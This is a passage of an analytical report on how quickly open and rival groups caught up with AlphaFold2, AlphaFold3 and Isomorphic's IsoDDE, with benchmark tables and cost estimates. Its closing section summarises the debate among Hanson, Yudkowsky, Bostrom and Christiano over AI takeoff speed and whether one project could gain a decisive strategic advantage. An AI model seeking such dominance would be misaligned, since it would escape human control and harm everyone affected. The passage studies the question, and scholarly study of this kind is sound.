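Suppose an atom is at 18 on one axis, the network estimates that it belongs at 10, and the noise level falls from 8 to 4. Because the noise level halves, the atom's distance from the estimate also halves, and it moves to 10 + 0.5 × 8 = 14. The network then makes a new estimate from the slightly less noisy structure. The real procedure also adds a little new noise at each step.

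AlphaFold2's structure module moved whole residues, each with a position and an orientation, but a drug has no residues. Diffusion moves individual atoms, so it works for any molecule. As with SimpleFold, each run gives a different structure, so users can generate many and keep the one with the highest confidence score, which helps particularly with antibodies.

Diffusion can produce ordered structure in parts of a protein that are actually floppy. To discourage this, DeepMind also trained AlphaFold3 on predictions from AlphaFold-Multimer, which shows such regions as loose ribbons.

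### A paper without code

At first, outsiders could use AlphaFold3 only through a free server that allowed ten predictions a day, later raised to 30, according to *A structural and functional bioinformatics study of QTY-designed retinylidene proteins*. The server was for non-commercial work and offered only a short list of ligands, so chemists could not use it to test newly invented drugs. DeepMind said it was balancing access for scientists against Isomorphic's commercial interests.

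More than a thousand researchers signed an open letter to *Nature* protesting that it had published the paper without the code, which its policy normally requires. Roland Dunbrack, who had reviewed the paper, said he had asked for the code and not received it. Days later, DeepMind promised to release the code within six months, and it did so on 11 November 2024. Academics could apply for the weights.

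The protest probably affected the release of AlphaFold3's code more than RoseTTAFold had affected the release of AlphaFold2's. DeepMind had apparently already planned to make AlphaFold2's code public when the RoseTTAFold preprint appeared, although it announced this only a few days later. It published the AlphaFold3 paper without the code, and promised to release the code only after people complained.

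The November release was still much more restrictive than the one in 2021. *Same Seed, Different Top Prediction* (2026) lists DeepMind's separate terms for the weights and the predictions. The terms for predictions forbid using them to train a similar structure predictor. OpenFold, RoseTTAFold2, ESMFold and SimpleFold were all trained on AlphaFold2's predictions, so this ruled out a shortcut that earlier groups had relied on. DeepMind also did not release the training code (Drug Discovery Online, 2025).

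The restrictions still affect researchers two years later. *Blitz* (2026) describes faster diffusion modules trained for AlphaFold3 and for its open rival Boltz-2. The team plans to release the Boltz-2 version openly but won't distribute the weights derived from AlphaFold3. Anyone who wants to use the team's AlphaFold3 code must apply to Google for the original weights.

### The followers

David Baker's laboratory published a co-folding network before DeepMind did. Its RoseTTAFold All-Atom appeared as a preprint in October 2023 and in *Science* in March 2024. It treats proteins as chains of residues and other molecules as networks of bonded atoms. The laboratory trained it on PDB structures and crystal structures of small molecules. It was much less accurate than AlphaFold3, placing 42% of ligands correctly in DeepMind's comparison on PoseBusters, against 76% for AlphaFold3.

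The models that came after AlphaFold3 mostly copied its design:

| Model | Developer | Public release | Months after AlphaFold3 paper | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelixFold3 | Baidu | August 2024 | 4 | Academic use |
| Chai-1 | Chai Discovery | September 2024 | 4 | Non-commercial at first, later Apache 2.0 |
| Boltz-1 | MIT | November 2024 | 6 | MIT |
| Protenix | ByteDance | January 2025 | 8 | Apache 2.0 (version 1) |
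| Boltz-2 | MIT | June 2025 | 13 | MIT |
| OpenFold3-preview | OpenFold Consortium | October 2025 | 18 | Apache 2.0 |
| Protenix-v1 | ByteDance | February 2026 | 21 | Apache 2.0 |
| ESMFold2 | Biohub | May 2026 | 25 | Open |
| OpenDDE | Aureka AI Research | July 2026 | 26 | Apache 2.0 |

Baidu's HelixFold3 and Chai Discovery's Chai-1 came out before DeepMind released any AlphaFold3 code, so the AlphaFold3 paper was enough to build from. Baidu followed the paper closely. Chai Discovery, a San Francisco start-up, added a protein language model, so Chai-1 can also predict structures from a single sequence (*PoseX*, 2025). Both companies reported accuracy on ligands close to AlphaFold3's.

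A small team at MIT released Boltz-1 a few days after AlphaFold3's code came out, and allowed commercial use from the start. The team estimated that Boltz-1 took about a quarter as much computing to train as AlphaFold3. They trained it on PDB structures and on data that the first OpenFold project had published, including structures predicted by AlphaFold2. Its successor, Boltz-2, was also trained on simulations of moving proteins and measurements of how strongly molecules bind, so it could estimate binding strength, which AlphaFold3 doesn't do.

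ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, kept improving Protenix. *Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* (2026) reports its developers' claim that Protenix-v1 was the first open model to outperform AlphaFold3 across varied tests under equal conditions, with the same training-data cutoff, a similar size and the same computing budget for predictions. The cutoff matters because a later one lets a model train on structures similar to those in the test.

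OpenFold3, built by Mohammed AlQuraishi's OpenFold consortium, took longer. Understanding AI reports that the money came from drug companies that did not want to depend on Google. In 2025 *Nature* expected the model in April, but the consortium launched a preview on 28 October, according to Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions*. Its developers said the preview was the only open model to match AlphaFold3 on single RNA molecules, but OpenFold's project page still listed "full parity on all modalities" as future work.

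The OpenFold Consortium released a second preview of OpenFold3 in March 2026 and described it as competitive with AlphaFold3 on most types of molecule. The consortium also published the training data, code and weights. DeepMind has not published all three for any version of AlphaFold. OpenFold3 has therefore been more useful as a base for other projects than as a rival to AlphaFold3 on accuracy.

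Baker's laboratory also developed RosettaFold-3. *Accelerating Biomolecular Modeling with AtomWorks and RF3* describes it as narrowing the gap between AlphaFold3 and open models. Its improvements include better handling of chirality, the difference between a molecule and its mirror image, which matters because a drug's mirror image may not work.

The designs are now so similar that one developer has converted the weights of seven models to run in one modified copy of AlphaFold3's program. Each set of weights keeps its original licence, according to Hugging Face's *AlphaFold3-family model weights, converted to run in one package*.

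### Early parity on ligands, late parity on antibodies

Boltz-2, Protenix and Chai-1 all report results comparable to AlphaFold3's on PoseBusters, and by that measure groups outside DeepMind caught up in about four months. But on FoldBench, a broader benchmark that Xu and colleagues published in 2025, AlphaFold3 led the first models that followed it on most tasks, and its lead was much larger on antibodies.

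Antibodies recognise an enormous range of targets, so the loops that bind the target differ from one antibody to the next. The sequence alignment contains few evolutionary clues about how a particular antibody and its target fit together. Researchers score predictions of this fit with DockQ, which measures how accurately a model reproduces the contact between two molecules on a scale from 0 to 1. A score of at least 0.23 is acceptable, at least 0.49 is medium quality and at least 0.80 is high quality.

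*Folding, Reasoning, and Scaling with Open-source Drug Discovery Engine* (2026), the report on OpenDDE, introduced a test of 164 recently released antibody complexes. Jang, Kim and Ahn (2026), in *Co-folding with a Soup of Representations*, later ran some of the same models on it. The table gives the percentage of predictions that were at least acceptable:

| Model | OpenDDE's developers | Jang and colleagues |
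|---|---|---|
| Chai-1 | 16.7 | – |
| OpenFold3 | 21.9 | – |
| Boltz-1 | 25.0 | – |
| AlphaFold3 | – | 47.7 |
| Protenix-v1 | 50.0 | 45.9 |
| ESMFold2 | 51.0 | 48.7 |
| OpenDDE | 66.4 | – |

The two columns are not exactly comparable, but they differ by only two to four points for models that appear in both. Chai-1, OpenFold3 and Boltz-1 therefore reached about half of AlphaFold3's level or less, although Chai-1 and Boltz-1 appeared within months of its paper. Protenix-v1 was the first open model in the table to come close, after 21 months.

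Jang and colleagues, at the Korean research university KAIST, provide the best independent comparison of the newer models. They built none of the four that they tested, although they did build a method for combining them. They gave every model the same alignments and let it make 25 predictions for each complex, then scored the one in which it was most confident. The figures are success rates in per cent:

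| Task | Cases | AlphaFold3 | Protenix-v1 | ESMFold2 | OpenDDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antibody and target, acceptable | 170 | 52.4 | 47.6 | 52.4 | 59.4 |
| Antibody and target, high quality | 170 | 24.7 | 22.9 | 24.1 | 29.4 |
| Two proteins, acceptable | 274 | 74.1 | 74.5 | 75.9 | 74.1 |
| Protein and ligand | 526 | 61.2 | 62.7 | 64.3 | 55.3 |
| Two proteins held together by a drug | 88 | 31.8 | 28.4 | 30.7 | 31.8 |
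| Ligands unlike the training data | – | 28.9 | 21.1 | 27.8 | – |

On ordinary pairs of proteins, all four models perform about equally. ESMFold2 also matches AlphaFold3 on antibodies and does slightly better on ligands. Biohub (2026) says it released ESMFold2 with a new protein language model trained on about 2.8 billion sequences. The team that began at Meta has therefore matched AlphaFold3 on these tasks, though ESMFold2 used alignments too in this test.

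On antibodies, Protenix-v1 succeeded in 81 of 170 cases and AlphaFold3 in 89, a gap of five percentage points. The gap may not be real, because with so few cases chance alone could shift each score by about four points. Part of it also comes from choosing among the 25 predictions for each case. Protenix produces good structures about as often as AlphaFold3 but is worse at ranking them. On average, 42.7% of Protenix's predictions and 43.3% of AlphaFold3's succeeded. Picking the most confident prediction raised AlphaFold3's score by nine points and Protenix's by only five.

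OpenDDE is clearly ahead on antibodies but six points behind AlphaFold3 on ligands. Its developers say they concentrated on contacts between proteins and do not claim to have optimised it for docking drugs. They reported 70.0% on the FoldBench antibodies, whereas Jang and colleagues measured 59.4% on their own set of antibodies. Different settings could explain a gap this large, but the gap is still a good reason not to rely on developers' own scores.

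AlphaFold3 also keeps an advantage on large assemblies. On 18 of them from CASP16, its average TM-score was 0.838, compared with 0.826 for Protenix-v1, 0.752 for ESMFold2 and 0.651 for OpenDDE. None of the open models beat it on ligands unlike those in the training data, which are the cases that matter most for a drug company working on a new target. AlphaFold3 itself succeeded on these less than a third of the time.

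### Isomorphic's unpublished successor

On 10 February 2026 Isomorphic Labs announced a successor, the Isomorphic Labs Drug Design Engine (IsoDDE), which it says is much better at these cases. The company published a 27-page report of results, *Accurate Predictions of Novel Biomolecular Interactions with IsoDDE* (2026), but did not release the code or weights or explain how to build the system. "It's a major advance, on the scale of an AlphaFold4," AlQuraishi told *Nature*, in a story that Scientific American reprinted as *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI*. "The problem, of course, is that we know nothing of the details."

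Isomorphic Labs reports these margins:

- On the hardest ligands in Runs N' Poses, the benchmark of unfamiliar binding sites that Jang and colleagues also used, IsoDDE was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold3.
- On 334 antibody complexes unlike its training data, it made 2.3 times as many high-quality predictions as AlphaFold3 and 19.8 times as many as Boltz-2.
- It estimated how strongly drugs bind more accurately than the best physics-based methods, which take far longer to run.
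- It found previously unknown pockets on proteins from the sequence alone.

The two antibody figures suggest that AlphaFold3 made about 8.6 times as many high-quality predictions as Boltz-2 (19.8 ÷ 2.3), so Boltz-2 was a weak baseline for this task. The margin of Isomorphic's system over AlphaFold3 is more informative, because the best open models now perform about as well as AlphaFold3. All these figures come from Isomorphic, and nobody outside the company and its partners can run the system to check them.

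Five months later, OpenDDE's developers wrote in their abstract that they had reached "IsoDDE-level co-folding accuracy". They were more cautious in the rest of their report, where they referred to a "remaining gap" on antibodies and said they had too little information about IsoDDE for a full comparison. The independent results suggest that the gap is large. In tests by Jang and colleagues, OpenDDE made 1.2 times as many high-quality antibody predictions as AlphaFold3, while Isomorphic reports 2.3 times as many for IsoDDE on a different set. On unfamiliar ligands, no open model has shown an improvement over AlphaFold3 comparable to the one Isomorphic reports.

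### Training on drug companies' private structures

Outside researchers have wondered whether IsoDDE's advantage comes from private data. Drug companies routinely determine structures of their targets with candidate drugs attached, and they keep most of these structures secret. The PDB has more than 240,000 structures, but only about 10,600 contain an approved or experimental drug, according to *AI Structural Biology (AISB) Network*, a page from Apheris, a Berlin company that helps drug firms train models together.

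John Karanicolas of the drug company AbbVie told *Nature* that drug firms' internal collections hold exactly what the PDB lacks. Human Progress' *Drug firms are building their own version of AlphaFold* quotes the story.

According to Apheris's *AISB Network Expands Federated OpenFold3 Initiative with Three New Pharma Contributors* (2025), AbbVie and Johnson & Johnson started a project to train OpenFold3 on such structures, and Astex, Bristol Myers Squibb and Takeda joined in October 2025. None of them wanted to show its structures to the others, so they used federated learning, in which each company trains a copy of the model on its own computers and sends back only the changes to the weights. Apheris's software combines these changes into one model, which goes back to the companies for another round.

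The companies trained on 20,167 private structures, roughly tripling the amount of drug-related data available to the model, and finished in under ten weeks. They tested the result on 1,056 other private structures. Apheris' *AlphaFold is running out of data* gives the scores:

| Measure | OpenFold3 before | After private training |
|---|---|---|
| High-quality contact between protein and ligand | 35.6% | 52.1% |
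| Ligand in the correct position | 28.9% | 46.8% |

The new model beat the best public model by 10 or 11 points on each measure. OpenFold3 had started about eight points behind that model on ligand position, so nearly half of its 18-point gain there was catching up. The combined model also did better than any version trained on one company's structures, so pooling the data helped.

These are the most direct measurements so far of what private structures add, but they come from Apheris, which sells the service. The test structures also came from the same five companies as the training data. Drug companies often study many similar molecules against one target, so the model may do worse on another company's targets than it did in these tests.

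The member companies own the new weights and have not released them. Private data has therefore given them a lead over the public models, even though they started from an open one. AbbVie, AstraZeneca, Bristol Myers Squibb and Johnson & Johnson are now training another shared model to predict how strongly drugs bind.

OpenBind, an initiative the British government announced in 2025, is trying to supply similar data to everyone. It planned to train OpenFold3 further on structures produced by its collaborators, according to Business Wire. In August 2026 it released an open model, OpenBind-0, along with 717 new structures of proteins bound to ligands for testing such models (Colbert, 2026, *New OpenBind-0 model and dataset benchmark co-folding tools in drug discovery*). These structures make a useful test set, but their number is a small fraction of what the drug companies used for training.

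### Secrecy, private data and money

Holding back AlphaFold3's code for six months did little to protect its lead on ordinary ligands, because Baidu and Chai Discovery could build models that came close using only the paper. The ban on training other models on AlphaFold3's predictions may have mattered more for antibodies, where such training could have saved rivals a lot of time. But nobody has published a model trained that way, so the size of the effect is unknown.

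IsoDDE is harder for outside groups to match because they don't have a method to copy. Max Jaderberg, Isomorphic's president, told *Nature* that the company's models are "profoundly different" from other efforts and that it has no plans to reveal how they work. Outside groups know what results are possible, as they did after CASP14, but they have nothing like the talk in which DeepMind listed AlphaFold2's main ideas.

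The role of private data in IsoDDE is disputed. Diego del Alamo, a structural biologist at Takeda, pointed out that Isomorphic had tried hard to get access to drug companies' structures, so outsiders can't tell how much these contributed. The company says its data strategy includes public, synthetic and licensed data. It has also built versions for its partners that use other data sources and differ from the one in the report. Gabriele Corso, who helped develop Boltz-2, doubts that private data was essential, because his team is still finding large improvements with public data.

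Jang and colleagues' experiment partly supports Corso. They translated several models' internal maps of pairs into a common form, averaged them and used one model to place the atoms. They didn't retrain the models, and they fitted the translation on only 3,000 public complexes. On antibodies, OpenDDE's success rate rose from 59.4% to 68.2% and Protenix's from 47.6% to 61.8%. Public data therefore contains more useful information than any one model has extracted. On unfamiliar ligands, however, the best combination only equalled AlphaFold3's 28.9%. New structures may be most valuable for these ligands, where IsoDDE's reported advantage over open models is also most striking.

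Money has not kept outsiders from reaching AlphaFold3's level. OpenDDE is one of the most expensive open models, with 400 GPUs running for six weeks and 64 newer ones for another week:

(400 × 6 + 64 × 1) × 168 hours ≈ 414,000 GPU-hours

At the $2 an hour assumed for OpenFold, that would cost about $830,000, eight times as much as OpenFold but affordable for a well-funded start-up. This excludes five weeks of data preparation on 80 GPUs and any failed experiments. The developers also compared several models and found that those trained with more computing generally did better on antibodies, with diminishing returns. The models also differed in design and data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of computing.

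Isomorphic raised $2.1 billion in 2026, according to AAP's *Isomorphic Labs secures $2.1 Billion funding*, and can spend far more than that on experiments and licensed data. But open developers have rich backers too. Biohub, which released ESMFold2, raised $1.8 billion for its wider biology programme that October, according to pharmaphorum's *Biohub raises $1.8bn for its 'virtual biology' initiative* (2026).

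By early December 2026, IsoDDE had kept its reported lead for ten months. The first rivals took less time than that to approach AlphaFold3 on ordinary ligands, but open models needed more than twenty months to match it on antibodies, even though its method had been published. The delay so far in matching IsoDDE could therefore be due to the difficulty of the problem as much as to Isomorphic's secrecy.

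## How long the lead lasted, and what shortened it

AlphaFold2's lead lasted from six and a half months to two and a half years, depending on what counts as catching up. David Baker's laboratory approached its accuracy in about half a year. Other groups had retrained it after about a year and a half, and the first substantially different network to match it appeared after two and a half years. Mohammed AlQuraishi estimated that academics working alone would have needed at least five or six years. He may be right, but there is little evidence for his figure.

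### Five lags

The lags below start from John Jumper's talk on 1 December 2020 and are rounded to the nearest half month. Each main figure uses an early date on which outsiders could run the system or read a full description of it. The last column gives other reasonable dates.

| Catch-up | System | Date counted | Lag | Lag by other dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usable tool approaching AlphaFold2 | RoseTTAFold | Preprint, 15 June 2021 | 6.5 | 5.5 (start of CAMEO test), 7.5 (journal) |
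| Free access to AlphaFold2 itself | AlphaFold2 | Code and weights, 15 July 2021 | 7.5 | 8.5 (ColabFold preprint), over 13 (commercial use of the weights) |
| Retraining at parity | OpenFold | Weights, 22 June 2022 | 18.5 | 12 (Uni-Fold's training code), 16.5 (Uni-Fold's reported score), 23.5 (OpenFold preprint), 41.5 (OpenFold journal paper) |
| Fast prediction from one sequence | ESMFold | Preprint, 21 July 2022 | 19.5 | 27.5 (journal) |
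| Different architecture at parity | RoseTTAFold2 | Preprint, late May 2023 | 30 | 24.5 (talk at CASP15) |

The choice of date changes RoseTTAFold's lag by only two months but OpenFold's by almost two years. It can also reverse the order of OpenFold and ESMFold, since OpenFold's weights came out a month before the ESMFold preprint, but its journal paper came out 14 months after ESMFold's. Journal dates are the worst guide because they depend on when a team submits and how long the reviewers take.

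Nobody could start retraining AlphaFold2 until DeepMind published the method in July 2021, so about 40% of OpenFold's lag was the wait for publication.

The estimate of 30 months for a different architecture to match AlphaFold2 could be too short or too long. RoseTTAFold2 did slightly worse than AlphaFold2 on the harder proteins in Apple's test, so a strict standard would put the date of parity later.

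However, Baker's laboratory was also working on other problems. When Baek presented early RoseTTAFold2 results at the CASP15 meeting in December 2022, her talk also covered the laboratory's work on screening protein pairs, predicting RNA and DNA structures, and designing new proteins. By then anyone could use AlphaFold2, so there was less reason to build a rival, and DeepMind's decision to release it may have delayed an independent model that matched it. Two years earlier, AlQuraishi had written in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* that once someone has solved a problem in any way, it becomes hard to justify solving it another way, especially to journals.

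The entries at CASP15 fit this explanation. Most groups there used AlphaFold2 in some form, according to Elofsson, and the standard version did better than more than half of them. A few groups clearly beat it, 24 months after Jumper's talk, raising the average TM-score on difficult targets from about 0.7 to about 0.8. But they mostly did so by giving AlphaFold2 better alignments or templates, or by having it produce thousands of varied predictions for each protein and picking the best.

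### How long academics would have needed alone

How much time DeepMind's disclosures saved depends on how long the field would have taken without them. AlQuraishi discussed this with a friend soon after CASP14. He guessed ten years and his friend guessed two, which made him wonder whether he was being too harsh. In July 2021, after reading DeepMind's paper, he settled on "at least 5-6 years". By that estimate, academics would have reached AlphaFold2's level between December 2025 and December 2026 at the earliest.

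*The AlphaFold2 Method Paper* bases its argument partly on the number of new ideas in AlphaFold2, which it judged enough for six or seven solid machine learning papers. Other researchers would have had to think of these ideas, test them and combine them. Facebook's research group had already released one, the MSA Transformer, apparently having developed it at about the same time as DeepMind.

He also warns against judging academic speed by RoseTTAFold's improvement over trRosetta, the laboratory's previous system, because RoseTTAFold used DeepMind's ideas. He would instead compare trRosetta at CASP14 with the laboratory's older Rosetta software at CASP13. Even that comparison overstates academic speed, because much of trRosetta's improvement came from the first AlphaFold. This approach is sensible, but he gives no figures for it, so readers can't check how he got from it to five or six years.

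Counting AlphaFold2's ideas probably makes the task look harder than it was, because a rival didn't need all of them. RoseTTAFold2, for example, did without two of the most distinctive. The estimate also covers only academics. Meta was already working on protein language models, and with its engineering talent it might have succeeded before academics did.

In 2018, AlQuraishi greatly underestimated DeepMind's progress but was roughly right about everyone else's, so his forecasts are more credible for academic groups than for DeepMind.

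There is also a case for his friend's estimate of two years. DeepMind took two years to get from the first AlphaFold to the second, and by CASP14 the other leading groups had just passed the first. At DeepMind's pace, they would have needed about two more years to match AlphaFold2. AlQuraishi's revised figure implies that academics would have taken about three times as long.

Demis Hassabis has described AlphaFold as "about five or six years' worth of work before CASP14", in Scientific American's *One of the Biggest Problems in Biology Has Finally Been Solved*. This is the same number as AlQuraishi's, but it doesn't support his estimate. It includes the years DeepMind spent building the first AlphaFold, which other groups no longer had to repeat. (AlQuraishi put the whole project at four years.)

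RoseTTAFold2 is the best evidence against the two-year estimate. One of the strongest academic laboratories needed 30 months to match AlphaFold2 with its own design, even with the help of DeepMind's paper and predictions. It would presumably have needed longer without them, although it would also have had more reason to hurry. Progress in this field has also been very uneven, so extrapolating from a few good years could easily lead to too optimistic an estimate. In 2018 AlQuraishi described a ten-year stretch of almost no improvement at CASP, which ended only around 2014. I therefore think a delay of several years is more likely than one of two years, but nobody can be much more precise than that.

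### How academics caught up with the first AlphaFold

Academics had already caught up with DeepMind once. The first AlphaFold won CASP13 in December 2018. That month, in *AlphaFold @ CASP13*, AlQuraishi judged that the runner-up had improved as much as the field usually did between contests and that AlphaFold had improved about twice as much, which put it roughly one contest, or two years, ahead. He attributed half of AlphaFold's improvement to simple ideas and half to engineering, and expected academic groups to make substantial progress "in fairly short order".

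Baker's laboratory and Jianyi Yang of Nankai University built trRosetta, which scored higher than AlphaFold. According to Yang Lab's *trRosetta News*, its public server opened on 1 August 2019, eight months after CASP13. A preprint followed in November, and the journal paper came out on 2 January 2020, 13 months after the contest. DeepMind's own paper, *Improved protein structure prediction using potentials from deep learning* (Senior, Evans and colleagues, 2020), was in *Nature*'s issue of 30 January, four weeks later.

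Yang, Anishchenko and colleagues (2020), in *Improved protein structure prediction using predicted interresidue orientations*, compared the systems on 31 CASP13 targets with no known relative to copy:

| System | Average TM-score |
|---|---|
| Zhang-Server, the best automatic server at CASP13 | 0.491 |
| trRosetta, basic network, distances only | 0.537 |
| First AlphaFold | 0.587 |
| trRosetta, full network, distances only | 0.592 |
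| trRosetta, distances and orientations | 0.625 |

Following AlphaFold, the group used a network to predict how likely each possible distance between two residues was, then used software to adjust the chain until it fitted those predictions. RaptorX, another academic system, had also predicted distances this way. Using distances alone, the full network matched AlphaFold. It outperformed AlphaFold once the group added its own idea, which was to predict how residues are turned relative to each other.

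This was not a blind test. Yang and colleagues had access to more protein sequences than the CASP13 entrants, and they warned that they might be overestimating their advantage. But the blind results at CASP14 confirmed that the field had improved. *High-accuracy protein structure prediction in CASP14* reports that the second-best method there beat the best one from CASP13.

Baker's laboratory helped pass the first AlphaFold within about a year, but took 30 months to match the second. Part of the reason is surely that AlphaFold2 was much further ahead. DeepMind had also been more open about its method in 2018. With only two cases, we can't tell how much each factor mattered.

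### Advantages that every follower had

Several things helped everyone who tried to catch up, so comparing the cases can't show how much each was worth.

After CASP14, everyone knew that accurate prediction was possible. AlQuraishi distinguishes between scientific problems, where nobody knows whether a solution can be found, and engineering problems, where experts know what a solution requires. Before CASP14, he thought, accurate prediction might have taken a year, a decade or a century. Afterwards, a laboratory could commit months of work to it without worrying that the goal was out of reach. Knowing that a result is possible is probably not enough by itself, though, because outsiders know what Isomorphic Labs reports for IsoDDE but, without a method to follow, have not matched it in ten months.

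Rivals also did not have to collect their own protein structures, because DeepMind had trained AlphaFold2 on public ones. Yang and colleagues trained trRosetta on 15,051 proteins from the PDB, and OpenFold's experiments later showed that 10,000 chains were enough to get most of AlphaFold2's accuracy.

Public blind tests gave everyone the same target and made the results hard to dispute. The CASP14 assessors saw the improvement since CASP13 as an example of what community benchmarking can do. But CASP had been running throughout the ten years when accuracy hardly improved. Blind testing helps a field recognise good ideas and copy them quickly, but researchers still have to come up with them.

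### Advantages that differed between cases

RoseTTAFold is the clearest case of disclosed ideas helping outside groups catch up, because its developers had a description of AlphaFold2's main features but no code or weights. *Without Code for DeepMind’s Protein AI, One Lab Wrote Its Own* (2021) reports that Hassabis announced DeepMind's coming paper three days after the RoseTTAFold preprint appeared, so the developers had finished the preprint before they knew when DeepMind would publish. trRosetta shows the same effect on a smaller scale.

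Elofsson calls DeepMind's CASP14 talk detailed, whereas AlQuraishi complained that it had almost no detail. RoseTTAFold took trial and error to develop, which supports AlQuraishi's account. Elofsson considers the release of the code more important than the talk.

DeepMind's released weights mattered most for access. Three academics built ColabFold in a month because they could use the trained network as it was. OpenFold's team could also use the weights to check their program before training it.

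The lead was shorter because competing models needed only modest computing. RoseTTAFold's final training run took eight GPUs four weeks. trRosetta also used less computing than the first AlphaFold, according to Du (2021), a guide to the trRosetta server. OpenFold's main run would have cost about $100,000 at the price assumed earlier. Few academic groups could have attempted it at a hundred times that cost, or $10 million. DeepMind's careful engineering, even if it was hard to copy, kept the cost of reproducing AlphaFold2 low.

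Strong existing laboratories helped shorten the lead. The two fastest academic responses, trRosetta and RoseTTAFold, came largely from the same people. Four of trRosetta's six authors also worked on RoseTTAFold, and one of them, Sergey Ovchinnikov, helped build ColabFold. These cases show how fast one exceptional group could respond. A field without such a group might have taken much longer. Having one mattered less after DeepMind published the full method, because companies such as DP Technology and Baidu could then retrain the network too.

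The first RoseTTAFold was not trained on AlphaFold2's predictions, so they can't explain how quickly it appeared. The predictions helped later, when OpenFold, RoseTTAFold2 and ESMFold trained on them.

DeepMind's disclosure of its ideas probably did the most to shorten its lead in accuracy. Both times academics made rapid progress with their own designs, they had heard DeepMind explain its approach but did not have its code. For biologists who wanted to predict a structure, the released weights helped more than everything else combined.

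### What would have failed without DeepMind's help

DeepMind could have stopped cooperating at several points. The effects in the table are my estimates, since nobody can test them.

| If DeepMind had revealed only | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| Its CASP14 results | A weaker or later RoseTTAFold |
| The results and the talk | RoseTTAFold much as it was, but no access to AlphaFold2 and no faithful retraining |
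| The results, the talk and the paper | Retraining possible but slower, and still no access to DeepMind's own model |
| All of these plus the code and weights | The lags that actually occurred |

Free access to AlphaFold2 would certainly have failed, because it required DeepMind's weights. ColabFold would have had only the less accurate RoseTTAFold to run.

OpenFold, Uni-Fold and HelixFold needed at least the paper, because the talk left out too much for anyone to rebuild the same network. They could probably have managed without the code, since Baidu and Chai Discovery later built their own versions of AlphaFold3 from its paper alone. But DeepMind's code was a useful shortcut for OpenFold's team and DP Technology, which both worked from it.

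RoseTTAFold is the effort to match AlphaFold2 that would most likely have happened in some form without Jumper's talk. Several of the ingredients already existed, and the laboratory could have combined some of them anyway. But it would not have known which ideas to keep working on after a bad first result.

It is harder to judge how much ESMFold gained from DeepMind's work. Its language model was Meta's own, so Meta could have predicted structures from single sequences without DeepMind's help, but the rest of the network followed AlphaFold2's design and most of the training structures came from AlphaFold2. trRosettaX-Single, which used an earlier Meta language model, had an average TM-score about 0.2 below ESMFold's on similar proteins. Some of that difference came from ESMFold's better language model, so the difference is only a rough upper limit on what ESMFold gained from DeepMind.

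## What the episode implies about leads in AI development

People who study the risks of advanced AI have argued since 2008 about whether a breakthrough could put one developer too far ahead for anyone to catch up. AlphaFold2 entered the argument in September 2021, two months after DeepMind released the code, as an example of how suddenly one laboratory can get ahead of the rest of its field. It has since also become an example of how quickly a field can catch up. But the case is an imperfect guide to general AI systems, because DeepMind helped the groups that followed it and AlphaFold2 did not speed up AI research itself.

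### Hanson, Yudkowsky and Bostrom on leaks and lags

The best-known exchange took place in late 2008 on the blog Overcoming Bias, mainly between the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. They debated takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. They returned to the same themes in person in June 2011, according to *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. Yudkowsky expected "a fast, local increase in capability", a phrase quoted in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*. By "fast" he meant weeks or hours, and by "local" he meant that one AI would improve itself until it could make technological advances that would take humans decades.

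Much of the disagreement was about whether insights leak from one project to another. Hanson thought progress comes mostly from many small improvements, which spread as firms copy each other, hire each other's staff and buy each other's products. In his view, a leading project gets most of its ideas from outside and can keep few of its own secret, so the whole field advances roughly together. Yudkowsky thought a few deep insights could matter much more than all the small ones, and he doubted that AI projects with different designs could make much use of each other's results. He also argued that an AI that improved itself would make its discoveries internally, perhaps faster than rivals could learn about them.

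In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks whether one AI project could get far enough ahead to dominate the world, which he calls a "decisive strategic advantage". His answer depends on how the project's lead compares with the length of the takeoff, the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence. In past races for important technologies, he found, the runner-up was typically a few months to a few years behind. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States, for example, and the United States launched a satellite four months after Sputnik. If takeoff lasts only days, a lead of a few months is enough for one project to finish before the next one starts. If it lasts decades, several projects will go through it together. If it lasts months or years, either outcome is possible.

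Other groups lagged behind AlphaFold2 by six and a half months to two and a half years, which is within the range Bostrom gives. DeepMind's lead was unusually large but lasted a typical length of time.

### The 2021 argument over AlphaFold2

In 2021 Yudkowsky argued at length in writing with Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who expected a more gradual takeoff. Christiano thought that before anyone built an AI with an enormous effect on the world, someone would build a slightly worse one with nearly as large an effect. That system would be profitable, so many companies would invest in improving it, and no single project could easily leap ahead.

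Yudkowsky used AlphaFold2 as a counterexample, saying that most of its ingredients had precedents in the field but only DeepMind knew how to combine them. The result astonished even specialists who had seen the first AlphaFold, and nobody had built anything 90% as good beforehand. He added that usefulness can jump even when the technology improves step by step, because AlphaFold2, unlike its predecessor, was accurate enough to start replacing laboratory methods.

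Christiano was less impressed. He guessed that AlphaFold2 had little economic value, though he did not know what it was good for or how many people had worked on the problem. He expected big jumps in areas where few people had spent much money, and thought they would become rare once companies were investing billions. He thought DeepMind's game-playing programs seemed to fit this pattern. He first estimated that AlphaZero, which mastered Go, was about five years ahead of the previous trend, and later revised that to ten, but he pointed out that hardly anyone had put serious resources into Go before DeepMind.

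Yudkowsky replied that breakthroughs often happen in areas that get little attention. The Wright brothers, for example, accounted for a tiny part of all spending on transport. Companies could therefore spend heavily on AI in general while the most important project went on outside the mainstream.

AlphaFold2's margin at CASP14 supports Yudkowsky on the size of the jump, but the evidence favours Hanson on how long a lead lasts. DeepMind's ideas spread, and Minkyung Baek and her colleagues made a lot of progress using what it had presented in half an hour. Yudkowsky's position partly allows for this. He expected outsiders to imitate Codex, OpenAI's programming model, but he worries about what a leader could do before the imitators catch up.

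### The case that leads are short

The optimistic argument is that if a lead as large as DeepMind's disappeared so quickly, the smaller leads that AI companies usually have over each other should disappear even faster. DeepMind had one of the clearest leads anyone has measured in AI, and more money, computing power and engineers than its academic rivals. Yet a university laboratory came close within seven months, and outsiders had retrained the whole system within 19 months. DeepMind was more secretive with AlphaFold3, but rivals still came close on ordinary ligands in about four months.

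DeepMind also gained no lasting control over structural biology while it was ahead. It won the contest and got the credit, and then most of the field started using its model.

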